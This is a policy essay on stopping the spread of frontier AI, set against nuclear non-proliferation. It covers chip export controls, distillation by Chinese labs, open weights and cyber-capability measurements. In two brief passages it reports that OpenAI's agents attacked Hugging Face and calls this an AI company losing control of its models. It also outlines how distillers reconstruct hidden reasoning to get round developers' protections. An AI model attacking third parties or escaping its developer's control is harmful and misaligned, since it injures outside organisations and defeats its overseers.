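Transit countries can do a good deal to stop AI chips from reaching China. 80,000 Hours reports that after the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, and Chinese customers can still use chips that stay in Malaysia.

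Until November 2026 such customers could rent chips they were not allowed to import. Most of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also uses a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried the training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. This route has no close nuclear equivalent, because a country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium has to bring the fuel home, and inspectors can count it.

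Chinese production is small mainly because China is short of lithography machines and memory. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Each chip is also weaker than its American rival. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and read its memory at about a fifth of the speed.

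### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. Its largest customer is Alibaba, and in late 2025 Megaspeed was reportedly Nvidia's biggest buyer in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. A sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. That sum would buy about 140,000 H100s at their launch price. Servers and newer chips cost more, so the true number was probably lower, but it may still have been enough for a frontier project.

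The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because it suspected the company of diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and American agents inspected its premises the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. But the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement in November 2026.

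On 13 November Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company founded by a former Megaspeed executive had obtained smuggled Nvidia chips for a data centre in Shanghai. Mohan (2026) points out in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* that the opening of the report didn't explain how the chips got there. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer and cites inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia. Nvidia's review in December 2025 found no evidence of diversion.

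Some of the servers in Bloomberg's report had first gone to Aperia, another Singapore cloud company. Singapore's police said in July 2026 that three Aperia companies would face fraud charges for falsely telling server makers that an Aperia company would be the end user. The police did not mention Megaspeed in their statement. If the charges are true, the method closely resembled that of Khan's front company in Dubai.

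Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist even though four government agencies wanted to, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Three days after Bloomberg's report, BIS announced new rules on renting compute. BIS said the rules were written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction.

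### The new rules on renting compute

The rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from China or another embargoed country. The limit also applies to chips already installed. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rules appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

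The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. A company renting just under the limit from one data centre would need about four years to repeat the training run of Llama 3.1 405B. It could rent the same amount from each of several centres, but BIS counts linked sites as one if they share a workload, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit therefore restricts large training runs more than serving customers, which separate sites can do independently.

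Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers everywhere have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This shifts much of the investigation to private companies, which risk penalties if they do it badly.

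BIS will review applications from data centres case by case, so the strictness of the rules will depend on its decisions. The rules may also be open to legal challenge, because BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, as the seller ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees asked Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, along with three other bills on chips, one of which would require chips to report their location.

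### Early evidence of the effect

Reuters reported in late November, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

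The new rules can't explain much of Zhipu's delay so far, because the company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and the rules took effect only on the 19th. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better protection against distillation, and expected the chip rules to delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The prediction for Moonshot is more clearly about chips, because the company trains on rented compute, mostly overseas, and one source said that capacity in China could not make up the loss. Moonshot has since been looking for compute in Europe, where ordinary chip shipments need no new licence but the 12 million limit still applies.

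The change affected data centres in Asia within days. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the new list, according to the Financial Times. Bloomberg, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the region had more computing capacity than it had customers for. Idle capacity before the February deadline suggests that Chinese companies had been a large part of the demand and that some data-centre owners did not wait for BIS to decide, but it doesn't show how much training those companies lost.

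DeepSeek's experience shows how difficult it is to replace American chips. In August 2025 it delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). It has since been rewriting its software, built for Nvidia's programming system, to run on Huawei's. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from sale to China. The post is weak evidence, but if true, it would mean that DeepSeek was still relying on Nvidia.

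In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but expects Chinese companies to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

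### Do the controls help?

Supporters of the controls think the near-term effect Chan describes is worth having, because if advanced AI arrives within a few years, even a one-year delay could matter more than China's position in the 2030s. 80,000 Hours, which favours stricter enforcement, adds that withholding chips costs American industry little for now. Amazon expects to be short of computing capacity in 2026 and 2027, so an American company will probably buy any chip that a Chinese company can't.

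As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that controls had cost the company the Chinese market and that selling there would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Nvidia would profit from such sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A developer who can't get Nvidia chips has to get Huawei's to work, and each one who succeeds makes it easier for the next to switch.

The Chinese government's behaviour weakens this argument. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, when the US government was willing to sell both. It evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not American chips are available, although earlier controls may have strengthened its resolve.

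The effect of export controls also depends on what the United States withholds. Banning finished chips gives Huawei more customers, while banning lithography machines and memory limits how many chips it can make. Huawei's main problem at present is production, so more customers would do little to increase its output quickly. The criticism that export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency therefore applies less to the controls on machines and memory than to those on finished chips.

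Another objection is that the controls make agreements with China harder to reach. After the November announcement, China's Foreign Ministry said that the rules violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention chips. Chip controls evidently don't prevent the two governments from talking, but talks commit China to very little, and a binding limit on AI would require far more of a government that is already under an embargo.

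### A supplier group that includes rivals

The Soviet Union took part in the London meetings from the beginning, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The guidelines cost both countries some export business but did not threaten their arsenals, since both already had nuclear weapons. Both also shared the American interest in non-proliferation.

Chip controls target China, one of the two leading powers. China has strong reasons to evade them and to build a supply chain the United States can't control, and once it has one, it can sell chips to anyone. Washington has already tried to limit Huawei's market abroad. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, even though the chips are Chinese designs.

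For now Huawei can't meet demand in China, so it has little to export. If it someday makes enough to export widely, the United States will no longer be able to keep advanced chips from a third country without China's help. The nuclear suppliers faced the same problem with France in 1974, and they solved it by bringing France into their group.

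## How capability spreads without chips

Chip controls don't prevent anyone from obtaining the results of training that another company has already paid for. A government or group can download published weights, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, steal weights or trade secrets, or learn the methods from papers and people. Depending on the route, the receiver still has to do anywhere from almost none to most of the work.

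### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Meta needed thousands of chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, but a single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run it, and anyone without a server can rent one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack costs about $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

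Publishing model weights has no close nuclear counterpart, because published nuclear information has never included the fissile material. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet Union soon had it translated. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified literature, and they produced a credible design. Building a bomb from either the report or the design would still have required fissile material. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be giving away working warheads that each recipient could copy for free.

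That comparison applies only to how the two spread, since most people who download a model use it for ordinary work. AISI lists several benefits: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A government that banned the publication of model weights would lose these benefits, whereas a state gives up no similar benefits by keeping its warheads to itself.

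Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve the model's protections or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once other people have the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented chips without using Zhipu's service, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

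### How long a dangerous capability stays in few hands

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous capability, attacking computer systems. It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically trained beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It then matched each open model with a closed one that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

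A second test measured whether a model could carry out a whole 32-step attack on its own, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI therefore concluded that the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

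AISI warns that its results don't show the gap in other capabilities, because it tested only cyber skills. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI considers the seven-month figure the weaker one because it rests on fewer tests. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

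The estimate may not hold for more capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. At the earlier pace, an open-weight model would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, fell well short of them. The Decoder reported on a joint test by AISI and CAISI that included 41 cases based on real flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten runs. Only three months had passed since April, so the result doesn't refute the estimate, but it suggests that the hardest skills may take longer to spread than the easier ones.

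If the estimate holds, defenders have four to seven months between the release of a closed model with a new cyber capability and the release of a similar model that anyone can download. They can patch many systems in that time, but it is little time to negotiate a treaty. Developers often keep their best models to themselves for some months before release, according to ChinaTalk, so one company has the capability for somewhat longer than four to seven months. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and only one other state had the bomb when it ended.

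The delay also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their best weights. If Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped, the gap between closed and open models would probably widen, even if Chinese capability kept growing at the same rate.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers capability using only a stronger model's answers. A company sends the stronger model many requests and adds the answers to its own model's training text. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. The company can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as rewards. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

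Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, three Chinese companies got access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and made more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer). In September, Anthropic accused seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the table, "agentic" means carrying out a task in many steps, usually with software tools.

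| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills or material sought |
|---|---|---|
| **February disclosure** | | |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| **September disclosure** | | |
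| Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning; cyber skills in a separate campaign |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | Coding sessions, grading of answers |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | no count | Recorded exchanges, bought from vendors or apparently collected by a reseller that MiniMax secretly owned |

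The September counts add up to about 190 million, twelve times the February total. The counts cover different lengths of time, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns, so the real growth could be smaller. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. If so, they sent Chinese data to an American company. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance footage, including views from outside military sites.

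Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, supports chip controls against China and has not published the logs behind its counts. But OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models in February, according to Just Security. On 8 September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The published figures don't establish that, because they measure what the companies took, not how much their models improved. The Institute for Progress estimates the gain at about six and a half months of the American lead, but from little evidence.

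One American accusation fits poorly with Anthropic's account. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with outputs from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot sent its requests mostly to the older Opus models, and Zhipu ran the only campaign against Fable that the report describes.

### The Chinese replies

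The Chinese government has answered these accusations more fully than the companies have. After Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, the company did not reply to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime as well in September.

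After the Kimi K3 accusations, China's Commerce Ministry said that the United States had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary, points out that the ministry denied the practice while calling it widespread. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry described distillation as neutral and common, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

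The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is weak if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The charge of double standards is stronger. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and one of the claims exceeds $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic says this was fair use. The legal questions differ, and nobody accuses Anthropic of using stolen credit cards to get the lyrics, but in both disputes a developer trained a model on material whose owner objects.

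### What the distiller still needs

A company can't build a frontier model from distilled answers alone. The American agencies put the amount taken since 2024 at billions of tokens. Even 100 billion would be less than one per cent of the 15.6 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. The answers therefore mostly refine a model that the company has already trained on chips it owns or rents. Anthropic similarly argues that chip controls also limit distillation.

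Anthropic can close the accounts, but it can't retrieve the answers or the models trained on them. Several of the accused companies then publish their models' weights, so a capability that one of them takes from a closed American model can reach anyone with a server, usually without the original model's protections.

### How well the countermeasures work

American developers now hide most of their models' reasoning. Claude, for example, gives users only a summary. Developers also run classifiers, programs designed to detect patterns typical of distillation, and Anthropic asks customers it suspects of distillation to prove their identity. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that such measures cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

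Both figures come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI's is based on its own testers, who may be less persistent than a competitor. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new measures. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the measures for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which is some outside evidence that they have an effect.

Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions. In programming, the distiller may not need the reasoning. It can see the code and the sequence of actions the model took, and it can run tests to see which code works. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese companies have gained most from American models.

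Withholding a model's answers on a subject may keep its skill in that subject from spreading through distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones. Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber skills. But in Anthropic's own research, distillation brought a model closer to dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers it was trained on contained little about those subjects.

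One company's protections can also divert distillation to another company's models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the protections and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, which it judged less well protected. Khan's network likewise went where controls were weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, but Anthropic complains that antitrust rules make this harder. Each company also sells answers to the public, so it can't withhold all of them from its competitors. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

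### Theft of weights and methods

A thief who copies a closed model's weights needs no more chips than someone who downloads an open model, and doesn't have to wait four to seven months for a similar open model. The thief could even take the weights before the model is released. Publishing weights spreads the capability to everyone, but a government that steals them has good reason to keep them secret, so its theft would probably spread the capability to only one more country.

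A leak can have the same effect as publication. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta had some copies taken down, but it could not remove them all.

Thieves can also take methods, such as training code or the design of a data centre. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such secrets save the receiver some failed experiments, but it still has to train the model. A court can punish the thief, but it can't take back what the other company has learned. Mahmood, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, expects that attempts to take American AI capabilities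 will escalate, and that China's security services will give them substantial support if they go far enough.

### Papers and people

Much of what a developer needs to know is public or goes with employees when they leave. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. The total computation in such cases was around 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/38,000 of the training run of Llama 3.1 405B. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop people from having ideas or testing them on a small scale.

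However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and only a developer with a lot of compute can find out which. This favours the American companies, but companies behind them can skip many of the large experiments if they learn what the leader has adopted. ChinaTalk adds that specialised training data and practice tasks often become much cheaper some months after the leading developers buy them.

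Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. That is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them, but one well-placed person can carry a technology abroad, as happened with the gas centrifuge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union held after World War II, helped develop a centrifuge there and took his knowledge to the West in the 1950s. European companies developed the design further, and A. Q. Khan took the plans for their centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s. Khan still needed years and a large plant to produce weapons-grade uranium.

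### The Soviet bomb and the stolen model

In the best-known theft of nuclear secrets, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one or two years.

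The Soviet Union nevertheless needed four years to build a bomb from the description, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. It mined uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and built a reactor and a separation plant in the Urals. The reactor started up in 1948. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, many of them prisoners.

Stolen AI methods are much like the description of the plutonium bomb that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Someone who has a competitor's training code still needs a data centre full of chips, just as the Soviet Union still needed a reactor to make plutonium. Distillation gives the receiver more than a description, but it still requires a capable model to start from.

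Training a model corresponds to making plutonium, but the comparison fails for weights because anyone who has them can skip training. They need only one server to attack a poorly defended company network, and need an industry only to use the model on a large scale. Running the model on 10,000 servers of eight chips each would take 80,000 chips, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

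A stolen model also loses its advantage sooner than a stolen bomb design. The plutonium bomb of 1945 could still destroy a city today, but a stolen frontier model may fall behind within months. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or learn to train models. Unlike a bomb, the stolen model can help with that training. Anthropic says that Alibaba, besides distilling Claude, used it to develop the software and practice tasks for training its own models.

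## What other states and private companies would gain from restraint

Supply restrictions only delay a government that is determined to have nuclear weapons, as Pakistan and North Korea showed. Non-proliferation has worked as well as it has largely because most governments decided they could do without the bomb. Around thirty countries have at least explored building one. Ten succeeded: the nine that have it today and South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs around 1990. For decades, Japan and Germany have had the industry to build one but have not done so.

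### Why most states did without the bomb

In Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises every party's right to civilian nuclear technology and commits the parties that have it to help the others. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

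Each party also benefits from its neighbours' promises. Argentina and Brazil ran rival nuclear programmes outside full IAEA safeguards in the 1980s. They gradually opened their plants to each other and set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, so neither needed to build a bomb out of fear that the other would.

The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when Washington was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. The US government threatened to end its support, and in 1976 South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The alliance reduced South Korea's need for a bomb and gave Washington a way to put pressure on it.

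Weaker promises have a worse record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but none promised to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Sanctions are harder to judge. American laws of the 1970s cut off aid to countries that trade in enrichment or plutonium-separation technology without adequate safeguards. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 but soon resumed it to get Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons anyway. But these cases probably make sanctions look weaker than they are, since the countries with the most to lose from sanctions may never have started a weapons programme.

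Many governments have complained that the treaty favours the states that already had weapons. India refused to sign, and its officials called it "nuclear apartheid". In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without weapons lost the chance to make another extension conditional on disarmament. At the failed review conference of 2026, the final draft weakened much of the wording on the nuclear states' obligations, according to the news agency IPS (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers were to blame for the lack of new disarmament steps, but the dispute over Iran caused the final breakdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

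The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal. The others evidently still get enough from their neighbours' restraint, their alliances or civilian nuclear technology to stay.

### What China and the United States offer

The nearest AI equivalent of Article IV would be access to models and the compute to run them. China and the United States both offer some of this access to other countries.

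In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the conference where he spoke released a global action plan on AI governance, according to Fudan University. Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the organisation covers only civilian AI. It is to match AI suppliers with users among its members, build members' skills, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. At the launch, Xi promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes and cooperation centres for developing countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

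Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no conditions. Members therefore get help with AI without renouncing anything, as if the NPT had kept Article IV, on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, but dropped Article II, under which non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons. Magliveras also describes no limit on what China itself may build.

By November, 38 states had signed, and China became the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says this happens on 26 November. But the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement took effect that same day, so the site may have confused the two events. At best, WAICO had only just come into legal existence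 by early December.

The United States offers AI for sale through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in the same month as Li's proposal. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and US officials promote them abroad. The companies may also get faster export licensing and help seeking federal finance. Chinese companies can't take part, and the packages must exclude Chinese technology at every important layer, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026).

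The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose a first group of 33 packages, and it planned to start taking applications for individual export deals on the 30th (Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026)). By early December, the programme had therefore approved sellers but had only just begun taking applications for individual deals.

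According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the programme's rules don't require buyers to refrain from building their own models. They favour proposals for countries where American support could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, thinks China may likewise use WAICO to find markets for its AI and to gather support for its positions at the UN.

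Competition between the United States and China is a serious obstacle to an AI version of the NPT bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals too, but both wanted fewer nuclear states and came to insist on safeguards when they sold reactors. If the United States now demanded restraint in return for access to its models, a buyer could turn to China, which demands none.

### Penalties, protection and a seat

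The American chip rules of November 2026 contain the closest thing to non-proliferation sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. These penalties are meant to keep Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. A country that trained a frontier model on its own lawfully bought chips would not incur them.

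A state that gave up frontier AI might also want protection from attacks that use it. American allies in NATO already have some, because the alliance has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual-defence clause. But a threat of retaliation works only if the defender can tell who attacked, which is usually harder with software than with missiles. It also doesn't prevent accidents in the protecting country, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that an AI company can lose control of its own models. The American packages must include cybersecurity, but the US government does not promise to defend the countries that buy them.

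States could also ask for a say in how others develop AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives its members a vote on a council that tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories join, a quorum will be 26, and 18 votes will pass a decision if only 26 members attend and all vote. China could therefore be outvoted. But none of the functions that Magliveras lists lets the council decide which models Chinese companies may train or publish. He also expects no binding rules from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

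For most countries, this kind of say would be worth more than their neighbours' restraint. Argentina is safer if Brazil has no bomb, but it gains very little if Brazil has no frontier model, because American and Chinese models would reach Argentina anyway. Restraint by the United States and China is what would protect it. The nuclear equivalent is Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the part of the bargain that the recognised nuclear powers have done least to keep.

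### Giving up growth as well as a weapon

A state that forgoes nuclear weapons can still have nuclear electricity, and Japan and Germany became rich without the bomb. A state that forgoes frontier AI could lose much more, because the same model can write software, help with medical research and plan a cyberattack. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say governments are investing so heavily in AI because of its potential to amplify a state's power. Hochberg, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, writes that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both economic and military reasons.

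One reply is that a country can use frontier AI without building it. It can rent a foreign model or download one, much as most countries with nuclear power import their fuel. Suppose that AI raises output by a fraction r each year and that a country gets each year's improvement L years late. Its output then falls short of what it would have been without the delay by

shortfall = 1 − 1 / (1 + r)ᴸ

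If r is 2 per cent and the delay is six months, the country loses about 1 per cent of its output. If it goes without AI for ten years, it loses 18 per cent. If r is 10 per cent, it loses about 5 per cent from the six-month delay and 61 per cent from ten years without AI. These growth rates are only illustrations, but AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, a range that includes the six-month delay used here. On these assumptions, a country loses far more by not using AI than by not building it. The calculation leaves out what the country pays for access, and the profits and skilled jobs that go to the country that builds the models.

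The reply is therefore quite strong for Kenya or Chile, which could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. It is weaker for France, Japan, South Korea and the richer Gulf states, which might come close to the frontier if they tried and whose promise not to try would matter most. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, a report by the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, lists WAICO's first 29 members. Of this second group, the list includes only Oman, if Oman counts as one of the richer Gulf states.

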